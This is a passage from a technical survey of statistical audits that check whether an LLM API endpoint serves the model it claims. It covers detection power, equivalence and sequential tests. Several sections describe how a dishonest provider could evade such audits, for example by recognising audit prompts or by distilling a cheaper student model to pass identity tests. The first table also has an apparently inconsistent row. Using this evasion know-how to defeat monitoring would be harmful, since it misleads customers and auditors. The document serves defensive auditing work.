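*API-TAIL* counts atypical answers in this way. TokenRhythm estimated the test's power by mixing real API answers from various substitutes into answers from its own copy of the claimed model. The table shows the power with 200 requests. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and long answers at most 400. The claimed model is Qwen3.8-27B in the first five rows and Gemma-4-31B in the last three.

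| Substitute | Relation to the claimed model | Short, ρ = 0.05 | Short, ρ = 0.10 | Short, ρ = 0.25 | Long, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | previous release | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | previous release | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | sibling with a different design | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | smaller sibling | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
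| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | other family | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | sibling with a different design | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | other family | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | other family | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results can be ranked because they come from one design. At 10% substitution, the test almost always detects a model from another family, usually detects a sibling model, and detects the previous release less than half the time on short answers.

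In the first row, the substitution rate is 10%, so an audit of 200 requests contains 20 substituted answers on average. The threshold for short Qwen answers is 7, so the auditor needs at least eight atypical answers to flag the endpoint. If the number of atypical answers roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a power of 0.33 corresponds to an average of 6.5 per audit, including the few that the claimed model contributes. Most of the 20 substituted answers are therefore not counted as atypical, presumably because the previous release writes most short answers much as the current one would.

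Raising the rate to 25% increases the expected number of substituted answers to 50, which is 2.5 times as many as before. By the same calculation, a power of 0.73 corresponds to an average of only about 9.5 atypical answers, an increase of less than 50%. One likely reason is that the substitute's answers raise the fitted temperature, which pushes some of them below the cutoff.

DeepSeek's answers stand out much more. When DeepSeek answers 5% of the queries sent to the Qwen endpoint, an audit contains only ten of its answers on average. The test still flags the endpoint 76% of the time, so most of those ten answers must be atypical of Qwen.

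Sending more requests usually increases power. When the substitute is the previous release from the outside provider, at 10% substitution, using 400 requests raises power from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones. With 100 requests, power is 0.19 on short answers and 0.41 on long ones. At 5% substitution, power is only 0.17 even with 400 short answers.

For one substitute, sending more requests made almost no difference. When the previous release came from the developer's own platform, power on long answers was at most 0.07 at every rate and budget that TokenRhythm tried, including 400 requests with 25% substitution. When the same release came from the outside provider, the test detected 25% substitution 98% to 100% of the time with 200 or 400 requests. *API-TAIL* does not identify the cause, but the long answers used each provider's default sampling settings.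 Settings that avoid unlikely tokens could keep the substitute's answers from scoring above the cutoff, and a test that counts only high scores would then miss them. An auditor can't tell from the claimed model alone whether a substitute will behave this way.

### Setting the budget before the audit

Most tests use a fixed number of requests, which may be far too many for an easy case and far too few for a hard one. IRIS (Zhang et al., July 2026) estimates the difficulty first. The auditor asks a trusted copy of the claimed model and a library of likely substitutes for random numbers or short random strings. A classifier trained on these answers then scores how unusual each new answer would be for the claimed model.

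To look for a complete swap, the auditor averages scores over several answers. As the number of answers m grows, the probability of rating an honest endpoint as more suspicious than a substituted one falls roughly exponentially. The auditor measures this error on batches of one to four answers from known models, fits a straight line to its logarithm, and extends the line to the target error. If the error were 20% with one answer, 10% with two and 5% with three, it would halve with each additional answer and drop below 1% with six. The actual procedure uses a shallower slope than the fitted one, because extending such a short line tends to underestimate the error slightly.

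The auditor completes this pilot and fixes the number of requests before sending any to the suspect endpoint, so the auditor can't keep sampling until the result looks suspicious. On a group of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the predicted errors were typically within about 20% of the measured ones. With an average of nine requests per pair of models, budgets based on the pilot reached the target reliability for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair received the same number of requests.

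To look for partial substitution, IRIS counts tells. The auditor measures in advance how often the claimed model produces one (a) and how often each candidate substitute does (q). If a share f of the endpoint's answers are tells, the estimated substitution rate is

ρ̂ = (f − a)/(q − a).

Suppose tells make up 2% of the genuine model's answers (a) and 60% of the substitute's (q), and the auditor finds 12 tells in 80 answers, or 15%. The estimated substitution rate is then 0.13/0.58, or 22%. If the substitute is not in the library, q is unknown but cannot exceed 100%, so the rate is probably at least 0.13/0.98, or 13%. Both figures have sampling error because 12 tells is a small count.

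Zhang and colleagues simulated partial substitution with answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. The number of requests needed for a ROC AUC of 0.95 was about 64 at 5% substitution, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Each batch therefore contains about three substituted answers on average, as expected if the number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the substitution rate. These figures are typical for pairs of distinct commercial models, and ROC AUC does not fix the false-alarm rate.

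A stricter version with 80 requests and a preset threshold had an average power of 0.85 at 30% substitution, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits of honest providers. It identified the substitute when that model was in the library, and its estimate of the substitution rate was off by about 4 percentage points on average. When Zhang and colleagues removed the substitute from the library, power fell only to 0.78.

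The average power of 0.85 covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of claimed model and substitute. The method excluded the other 54 because the models differed too little. These include close relatives within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families, pairs of Gemini and Gemma models, and some pairs in which the claimed model's single answers are not distinctive. If the test had no power on the excluded pairs, the average over all 272 would be 0.68. With a pilot, unlike with a fixed budget, the auditor can at least learn in advance that a pair is too close for an affordable audit.

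### Why audits should resemble ordinary traffic

The calculations above assume that every request is equally likely to go to the substitute. Zhu and colleagues allow this probability to depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. A provider that recognises audit requests can answer them with the claimed model and keep substituting on other requests, in which case the test measures the substitution rate only for audit requests.

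Suppose a provider substitutes 30% of ordinary requests but recognises nine out of ten audit requests and answers those with the advertised model. Only 3% of audit requests then reach the substitute. If the substitute is close to the advertised model, the auditor needs 100 times as many requests to detect it as if the provider recognised none of them. A provider that recognised every audit request would always pass, however many the auditor sent.

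A provider can recognise an audit by its benchmark questions, repeated prompts, requests for random strings, one-letter prompts or limit of one output token. An auditor can avoid that limit by requesting an answer of normal length and analysing only the first few tokens, but this loses part of the savings from short outputs.

The best test prompts are often the customer's own past requests, with private details removed. They resemble the customer's normal traffic and measure substitution on the kind of work the customer pays for. However, each request gives a weaker signal, since ordinary prompts are rarely as sensitive to small changes as border inputs. A provider can also evade detection on realistic prompts by training the substitute to imitate the claimed model.

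The timing of requests matters even when the provider is not trying to evade audits. Cai and colleagues mention that a provider may reroute requests when the claimed model is overloaded. If this happens only at busy hours, 200 requests sent within ten minutes may all go to the claimed model or all to the substitute. An auditor who spreads the same 200 requests over a week gets a better estimate of the average substitution rate without using more tokens.

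## Can a substitute be trained to pass?

A dishonest provider can make a cheaper substitute harder to detect by training it on the claimed model's answers. This is called distillation, and the cheaper model is the student while the claimed model is the teacher. Developers also use distillation openly to make small models that respond faster or run on a phone.

### Why imitation weakens every test

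Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. As in ordinary next-token training, the loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant. Here the divergence is from the teacher's answers to the student's, and it limits the advantage of every test. Lowering the loss lowers this divergence by the same amount. If training cuts the divergence of a 30-token answer from 0.03 nats to 0.003, the minimum number of queries for error rates of 5% rises from 54 to about 540.

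The provider does not need to know which test the auditor will use. In Cao and Vempala's proof, if any test has an advantage, a slightly larger model could reach a lower loss. The model size that guarantees success grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the largest advantage any test may have, so halving ε multiplies the size by 16. A smaller model might do equally well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

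### Imitating a list of prompts and imitating a model

Training lowers the student's divergence from the teacher on the training prompts, but lowers it on other prompts only to the extent that the training generalizes. Matching the teacher on a short, known list of prompts is therefore much easier than matching it on all prompts.

Memorizing the answers to a fixed test takes far less capacity than storing all the facts a large model can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that the founding year of an institution contains about 9 bits of information, and cites research estimating that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If an auditor always asked for the same 400 founding years, the answers would contain 3,600 bits, which fewer than 2,000 parameters could hold. By the same estimate, a model with 405 billion parameters can hold between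 100 and 200 gigabytes of facts. A substitute with 70 billion parameters could hold about a sixth of that, however long it trains.

Computation also limits broad imitation. Cao and Vempala give the example of asking for the prime factors of a large number. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, a model that writes one token at a time will fail once the number is large enough. An auditor can easily check the answer by multiplying the factors.

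*One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that a provider would find it hard to prepare for an innocuous everyday question without imitating the whole model. This is plausible for questions the provider cannot predict, but much less so for a fixed, public list, such as the 40 probes used for the one-word fingerprints.

### Defining indistinguishability

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines successful imitation through a game:

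1. A challenger secretly flips a fair coin and connects a tester to either the teacher or the student.
2. The tester sends at most q prompts from a stated prompt distribution, and may choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
3. Within a computing budget t, the tester guesses which model answered.

The tester's advantage is |Pr(correct guess) − ½|. For a given ε, q, t and class of testers, the student is indistinguishable from the teacher if no tester in the class has an advantage above ε. Hasan's advantage ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is half the difference between a test's power and its false-alarm rate.

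A student that fools every tester allowed one prompt may fail against a tester allowed 100, and one that passes on recipes may fail on program code. An experiment can try only some of the testers in a class. If any of them can tell the student from the original model, the two are distinguishable, but if they all fail, an untried tester might still succeed.

### The Qwen and Llama experiments

Hasan tried this with two pairs of small models, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the 3-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to imitate the 3-billion-parameter version. The 5,000 prompts covered ten categories, including coding, summaries, ambiguous requests, safety-sensitive questions and prompts with typos. Hasan trained each smaller model only on the text of the larger model's answers to 4,000 of the prompts and kept the other 1,000 for testing.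 Training changed only a small set of weights added to the smaller model.

The students' answers moved closer in meaning to the teachers'. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, Qwen's score rose from 0.788 to 0.862 and Llama's from 0.814 to 0.874.

Hasan then trained two small text classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to decide from a prompt and an answer whether the teacher or the student had written the answer. The table shows averages over three training runs. An accuracy or ROC AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

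| Student | DistilBERT accuracy | DistilBERT AUC | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before distillation | 0.778 | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.656 |
| Qwen, after | 0.598 | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
| Llama, before distillation | 0.649 | 0.702 | 0.657 | 0.737 |
| Llama, after | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.527 |

DistilBERT's advantage against the Qwen student fell from 0.278 to 0.098. These figures are for a single answer, and an auditor can combine many. If the classifier's errors are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote needs 7 answers to reach 95% accuracy before distillation and about 70 afterwards. Detection therefore remained possible after distillation in this case, but required about ten times as many answers.

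The choice of classifier also matters. An auditor using only RoBERTa on the distilled Llama student would have found nothing, while DistilBERT still had a small advantage of 0.045. RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.499 barely varied between runs, which would happen if it gave every answer the same label, so it may have failed to learn.

Hasan also showed a Llama model the Qwen teacher's and student's answers to the same prompt and asked which was the teacher's. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Hasan kept only the pairs for which it chose the same answer twice. Its accuracy on these pairs fell from 65.8% before distillation to 58.1% afterwards, so its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081. The share of consistent choices also fell, from 64% to 53%; random guessing would give 50%. If the inconsistent pairs count as guesses, the advantage falls from 0.102 to 0.043.

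The judge still did best on prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or rewording, technical questions and coding. It performed close to chance on general questions, summaries, ambiguous requests and safety-sensitive prompts.

The experiments are limited evidence about API audits. The models are far smaller than those providers sell, and Hasan did not run any established audits, such as Model Equality Testing. The teachers answered at a low temperature, so the students mostly learned the teachers' most likely answers. A test that samples at a temperature of 1 might still find differences in the less likely answers. On the other hand, Hasan's classifiers learned from answers labelled "teacher" and "student". An auditor could label answers "reference" and "endpoint" instead, but would have to buy enough of them to train a classifier as well as run the test.

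*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that weaker models could be cheaply adapted to pass several published identity tests.

### Fresh prompts

An auditor can respond by writing new prompts for every audit. This defeats a student that has only learned the answers to a published list.

New prompts are less effective against a student model that was trained on prompts of the same kind. Hasan tested the students on 1,000 prompts they had not seen in training, and the training still made them harder to identify. Hasan built all 5,000 prompts from templates, so the new ones resembled those used in training. An auditor therefore needs new kinds of prompts as well as new wording.

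New prompts can also be easy to recognise. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for coding agents, which are services that read, edit and run code for a customer. Each audit uses new tasks, with different numbers and test cases. Even so, when the researchers gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits, it recognised at least 99.6% of further audits built from synthetic tasks and wrongly flagged only 1% of other requests.

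### Prompts from the customer's own work

Audits that use real work are much harder to recognise. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with real bug reports from the same software projects as the other customers' requests. At the same 1% rate of wrong flags, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of the audits, about what guessing would achieve. Even with 300 leaked audits, its ROC AUC was no higher than 0.536. The safest audits use requests that the customer has never sent to the provider under test, because the provider has already seen the old ones.

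Ordinary work may not reveal a close substitute. CertClaim combines an agent's behaviour during coding tasks, run in batches of six sessions, with its answers to separate short probes. Over four batches, behaviour alone exposed a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B and another lightly edited copy in at most 17.5% of audits. With the probes added, one batch exposed both every time. But the probes look different from agent traffic. When Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that answered half of the probes with the claimed model, detection fell to 15% for the 4-bit copy and 10% for the other.

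Lu and colleagues also extend the total variation bound to tests with a composite null, which covers more than one honest configuration. The power of such a test can exceed its false-alarm limit by at most the total variation distance between the substitute's answers over the whole audit and those of the nearest honest configuration. If a student model matches its teacher on the customer's own work, a test cannot detect the substitution, whichever prompts from that work it uses.

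CertClaim tested blends of the weights of Devstral, a coding model, with those of its previous release. With up to 25% of the older model in the blend, the short probes flagged it at most 8.3% of the time, even with 1,600 prompts. None of the substitutes in the study was a smaller model trained to imitate the claimed one, so CertClaim's otherwise strong results do not show how well it would detect a distilled model.

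### Questions that need knowledge a smaller model lacks

Rare facts are a promising basis for a test because a small model can't store all of them. Li asked 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in scores, and newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. But reasoning takes fewer parameters every year, so small models may soon solve puzzles that only large ones can solve today.

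Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, or KBF, is the method that Fang and colleagues used in their audit of resellers. It looks for facts at the edge of what the claimed model knows. Every model knows the common facts, and on very obscure ones the claimed model's own answers vary. In between are questions to which it gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. The method has three stages:

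1. **Finding questions.** The auditor asks the reference to propose names and numbers in 15 subject areas, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages. The auditor turns these into questions, puts them to the reference several times and keeps those with stable answers. An optional filter removes questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
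2. **Measuring the reference's own variation.** The auditor asks all the questions again and counts how often the reference contradicts its stored answers. A 99% upper confidence limit on this rate, p₀, allows for chance.
3. **Testing the endpoint.** The auditor puts the questions to the endpoint, counts the mismatches and flags the endpoint if a mismatch rate of p₀ would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

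For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the reference gave inconsistent answers to five of them (1.6%). This puts the upper limit p₀ at about 4.1%, so the auditor would flag an endpoint with 20 or more mismatches.

In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues used 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families and tested every substitution in which the served model was cheaper than the claimed one or in the same price class. KBF detected all 155 substitutions, including 12 within the same family, and flagged none of the 16 endpoints when they served the claimed model. In September 2026 the researchers built new question sets for 28 endpoints and again had no false alarms. With none in 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6% (the 95% upper limit).

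KBF can also detect a provider that substitutes only part of the traffic, and a second round of questions makes it more sensitive. In simulations with budget substitutes, KBF had a 95% chance of detecting substitution once the substituted share of traffic reached 22% to 50% with one round, or 15% to 34% with two. Substitutes closer in class to the claimed model had to handle more of the traffic to be detected as reliably, 34% to 75% with one round and 22% to 55% with two.

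Fang and colleagues advise auditors to keep their questions private and change them between audits, because a provider who knew the questions could prepare for them. Old questions can also cause false alarms if the claimed model changes. After about six months, GLM-5's answers differed from its own stored answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. New questions are affordable. The team spent $7.07 to find 3,696 questions for six leading models, and the most expensive single audit cost $0.67.

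Lu and colleagues compared KBF with their own method and got worse results for it than Fang and colleagues had. Fang and colleagues found no false alarms in 30 trials on five models when they varied the system prompt, the temperature and the reference material supplied with the question. In Lu and colleagues' tests, KBF flagged an honest Qwen3.5-27B service in 67.5% of audits when the service used the developer's recommended settings for reasoning. They also found that KBF did no better than guessing at detecting further-trained versions of the claimed model, which is unsurprising because those versions start with the same stored facts. For the same reason, KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantized copies.

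Fang and colleagues did not test KBF on a model trained to imitate the claimed one. In their closest experiment, a system prompt told 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6. The models' answers stayed consistent with their own earlier ones, so the false name did not change their fingerprints, but none of these models had learned anything from Claude. A much smaller imitator would probably fail on private questions because it can store less. A search tool might help it find correct answers, but would not lead it to repeat the claimed model's mistakes. An imitator of similar size to the claimed model would not have this storage limit, but it would save the provider less money.

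### What does the customer lose?

If no test can tell the student from the teacher on the customer's own tasks, the student must be about as accurate as the teacher on those tasks, because, as Cao and Vempala point out, a check for correctness is itself a kind of test. If the total variation distance between the two models' answers is 0.02, the share of correct answers can differ by at most 2 percentage points. However, an audit that finds no difference does not establish that the distance is so small, and even a small average distance can hide serious failures.

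A small student is most likely to fail on rare facts, and an audit can miss those failures. Suppose it fails only on questions about an uncommon drug interaction, which make up one in 1,000 requests. These failures add at most 0.001 to the total variation distance, and an audit of 200 requests has an 18% chance of including at least one such question. A company that sends a million requests a month would still receive about 1,000 wrong answers.

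**Long tasks.** Small differences add up when an agent works through many steps. If the teacher makes a fatal mistake in 0.1% of steps and the student in 0.5%, a tester who looks at single steps will hardly notice the difference. Over a task of 50 steps, the teacher succeeds 95% of the time and the student 78%. Longer observation can also make a substitute easier to detect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in place of Claude Opus 5.5, Lu and colleagues detected it from its coding behaviour in 42% of audits with one batch of tasks and in all audits with four batches.

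**Safety behaviour.** Hasan compared which prompts the Qwen teacher and student refused or answered only with safety limits. They agreed on 86.1% of the test prompts after the student had trained on 500 answers, and on only 87.6% after 4,000. A customer who runs a public chatbot may depend on refusals that ordinary test prompts never trigger. Lu and colleagues' substitutes included a copy of Qwen3.5-27B altered to stop it refusing requests. After they recalibrated Model Equality Testing to allow for honest changes of settings, it did worse than chance at distinguishing this copy from the original. The copy's behaviour on coding tasks revealed the substitution in 22.5% of audits with one batch and in every audit with four.

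When a customer pays for a named model, the published safety evaluations, the customer's own acceptance tests and any results reported to a regulator describe that model, the teacher. Nobody has done the same work for an undisclosed student. The provider can also replace the student at any time, so a student that matched the teacher last month may not match it today. The student is cheaper to run, and the provider keeps the saving, which the customer might have preferred as a lower price. In CertClaim, a claim consists of a model and a list of permitted settings, including the numerical precision of the weights. If a contract specified the model and settings this way, serving a distilled student would be a breach even if its answers were just as good, but the customer could not prove the breach from the answers alone.

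## Does passing a test show that the model is the claimed one?

A passed test shows only that the auditor did not find a difference. Most tests used on APIs start from the null hypothesis that the endpoint and the reference are the same. Zhu and colleagues assume identical behaviour, Chauvin and colleagues assume unchanged model parameters, and Miao and colleagues assume that both endpoints give each possible answer to a probe with the same probability. After a pass, the models may be the same, or the test may have lacked the power to tell them apart.

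A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the test has more power. Suppose an auditor thinks an endpoint is equally likely to serve the claimed model or one particular substitute, and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test has 99% power against that substitute, a pass raises the probability that the endpoint serves the claimed model from 50% to 99%. If it has 6% power, as Gao and colleagues' test did against an 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, a pass raises the probability to 50.3%.

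Treating a pass as proof of no difference is a common mistake in other fields too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a count showing that about 38% of articles with nonsignificant results in one psychology journal concluded that there was no effect.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The auditor chooses a distance D between the two models' answers and a margin θ, the smallest difference that would matter to the customer. The hypotheses are

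H₀: D ≥ θ against H₁: D < θ.

The auditor certifies the endpoint only if the data reject H₀. The method comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

An equality test protects an honest provider by limiting the chance of a false accusation to 5%. An equivalence test instead protects the customer by limiting to 5% the chance of certifying an endpoint that differs by θ or more. An honest endpoint may miss certification because the auditor collected too few answers, so missing it does not amount to an accusation against the provider.

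Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, distinguish equivalence tests from tests that merely ignore small differences:

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What a pass without rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 (equality) | The models differ | Neither conclusion |
| D ≤ ε (tolerance) | The models differ by more than ε | Neither conclusion |
| D ≥ θ (equivalence) | The models differ by less than θ | Neither conclusion |

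A composite null lets more honest endpoints pass, but passing still does not certify that an endpoint serves the claimed model, which is the same limitation as in the second row. Even *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) makes closeness its null hypothesis, so its test can give evidence that two datasets are too far apart, but not that they are close enough.

### Two one-sided tests

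The simplest equivalence test compares a single number, such as the share of correct answers. Let Δ be the true difference between the endpoint and the reference, and m the margin. The auditor tests two hypotheses, Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m, each with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. If the auditor rejects both, they can conclude that the difference lies between −m and m.

The auditor can get the same result from a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which leaves 5% outside each end. If the whole interval lies between −m and m, both tests reject.

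Suppose the endpoint and the reference answer the same n questions, and exactly one of the two is right on 12% of them. If the observed difference in accuracy is d, the 90% interval is approximately d ± 1.645√(0.12/n). The table shows four possible results for a margin of 2 percentage points. The fourth column uses an ordinary equality test with a 5% limit.

| Questions | Observed difference | 90% interval | Difference found? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
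|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −1.3 to 2.3 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.9 | Yes | No |

The first endpoint would pass an equality test, but 1,000 questions are too few to certify it. The third would fail one even though the difference is too small to matter.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions such a test needs, using 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. On the MMLU exam, typically one model was right and the other wrong on 14% of the questions. Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. However, it gives each one-sided test 80% power, so if the true difference is zero, both tests reject only 60% of the time. Lakens's formula corrects for this and raises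 the numbers to about 3,000 and 12,000.

The number of questions a test needs depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compression changed fewer of the models' results on it, so a test using GPQA needs only about a third as many questions.

Two models can also have equal accuracy but differ on many answers. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A customer who relies on particular answers should set a margin for the share of changed answers as well as for the score.

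Liu and Gandy's test compares whole distributions instead of a single score, using the unsquared maximum mean discrepancy as the distance. The true distance between two models is at most the distance between their samples plus the distance of each sample from its own model. The auditor estimates the last two distances by repeatedly resampling the answers, and certifies the endpoint if the total stays safely below θ. A simpler version based on the normal distribution has more power but certifies too many endpoints when the margin is small.

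The certificate covers only what the kernel measures. The Hamming kernel compares token frequencies at each position, so an auditor using it could certify a model that combines tokens quite differently from the claimed one.

### What 300 clean answers establish

An auditor can also show that a particular kind of answer is rare. Suppose the auditor defines a forbidden answer in advance, such as a drug dose above the legal maximum, and finds none in 300 independent queries. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9% at p = 1% and lower for higher rates, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/n for n queries.

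The result applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sent. If the 300 prompts were about common painkillers, the result doesn't show how the model answers questions about chemotherapy. Even for the kind of prompts tested, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 forbidden answers in a million requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, none of them forbidden.

The result also does not cover events that the auditor did not check. All 300 answers could have come from a substitute that gives safe doses but invents its references. The auditor cannot look through the answers afterwards, pick something that never appeared and apply the same limit to it, because any sample lacks countless things. To set limits on the rates of ten kinds of forbidden answer at once with 95% overall confidence, the auditor can allow a 0.5% error for each, which raises each limit from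 1% to about 1.8%.

### Why no finite audit can certify exact equality

Every equivalence test needs a margin above zero because no fixed number of requests can reliably rule out very rare substitution, even if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying an unequal endpoint. If a provider substitutes each answer with probability ρ, an auditor who sends n requests has a (1 − ρ)ⁿ chance of seeing only answers from the claimed model, just as with an honest endpoint. At one substitution per million requests, that chance is 99% for an audit of 10,000 requests.

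As ρ shrinks towards zero, the chance of certifying this provider approaches the chance of certifying an honest one. The rule caps the chance of certifying this provider at 5%, so an honest provider's chance can't exceed 5% either. An auditor who applied the rule would therefore fail to certify honest endpoints at least 95% of the time, however many requests they sent.

Exact equality is also the wrong standard for honest providers. Rounding and software differences change their output slightly, and Liu and Gandy point out that, with a large enough sample, an equality test will reject a provider for any such difference. Because of both problems, the test should allow differences within a set tolerance.

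### The price of a tolerance

A tolerant test should accept an endpoint whose total variation distance from the reference is at most ε₁ and reject one whose distance is at least ε₂, a larger threshold. Between the two thresholds, either result is allowed. If the test wrongly accepts endpoints at or beyond ε₂ less than 5% of the time, passing it certifies with 95% confidence that the distance is below ε₂.

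Tolerance can require many more samples when there are many possible answers. Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, explains that the auditor can no longer reject just because there is a clear deviation from the reference, but has to measure how large the deviation is. For N possible answers, the required sample grows from about √N to about N/log N when the two limits are fixed and of similar size. The proof of the lower bound uses two distributions, one close to uniform over all N answers and the other over only half of them. Small samples from the two contain similar numbers of answers that appear once, twice or more often, so the samples look alike even though the distributions are far apart.

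Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost between these extremes. Up to constants, an auditor who knows the reference probabilities needs at least

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

samples, and their own test needs at most the same expression without the division by log N. The table applies the two formulas to one output token, with ε₂ = 0.1 and constants left out.

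| Tolerance ε₁ | Llama 3 vocabulary (128,256 tokens) | 20 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 37,000 to 49,000 | 450 |
| 0.01 | 47,000 to 160,000 | 450 to 470 |
| 0.05 | 310,000 to 3.2 million | 610 to 950 |

Allowing a very small tolerance adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed, but a tolerance of half the rejection distance multiplies that number by at least 8 for the full vocabulary. With 20 possible tokens, the same tolerance at most roughly doubles it. Tests with few possible outcomes, such as one-word answers or tool choices, are therefore much better suited to certification than tests on long text. Canonne and colleagues prove that tolerant testing, like exact testing, needs fewer samples when the reference distribution is concentrated on a few answers.

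The number of extra samples that tolerance requires also depends on the distance measure. Canonne notes that tolerance does not raise the required sample size for the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in probability. But two distributions can have a small ℓ₂ distance and a large total variation distance. If a substitute raises the probability of 5,000 tokens by 0.00002 each and lowers that of 5,000 others by the same amount, the ℓ₂ distance is only 0.002, while the total variation distance is 0.1.

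### A test that can be checked after every sample

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of requests in advance. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a test that allows differences up to a set tolerance and lets the auditor check the result after every sample. It compares scores from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as how toxic an answer is.

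The method treats evidence as winnings in a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Send a prompt to the baseline model and the current model, and score both answers. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Use a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, to bet on how the two models differ. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. Flag the current model if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

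If φ(b) is 0.3, φ(b′) is 0.1 and the tolerance is zero, the wealth grows by 20%. Seventeen such results in a row would raise it above 20.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The wealth then does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit covers the whole series of checks, so the auditor can stop or continue at any point.

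In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models and compared toxicity scores with a tolerance of zero. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

They then set the tolerance to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test still flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. As they raised the tolerance towards each version's distance from the original, the test flagged that version less often, as intended.

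The right tolerance can be hard to find. For two of the models without safety training, the estimated distance kept rising as Richter and colleagues added data. The answers they tested could be up to 100 tokens long, so the results do not show how the test performs on shorter fragments.

The null hypothesis here is that the distance is at most ε, so even if the test never flags a model, it has not shown that the model is close to the claimed one. The test also cannot detect changes that do not affect the chosen score, and Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger.

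### Repeated audits

An auditor who runs a separate test every hour, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect 8,760 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms a year even if the provider always serves the claimed model. The chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 71%.

The auditor could divide the 5% among the year's tests, leaving about 0.0006% for each. If the test statistic is normally distributed, each test would then need almost four times as many samples to keep 90% power. A permutation test would need more than 175,000 shuffles to produce a small enough p-value.

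A betting test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the endpoint's whole lifetime, but it can be slow to detect a late substitution. If a year of answers from the claimed model has reduced the test's wealth to 0.01, the wealth must grow 2,000-fold after a substitution to reach the alarm threshold of 20.

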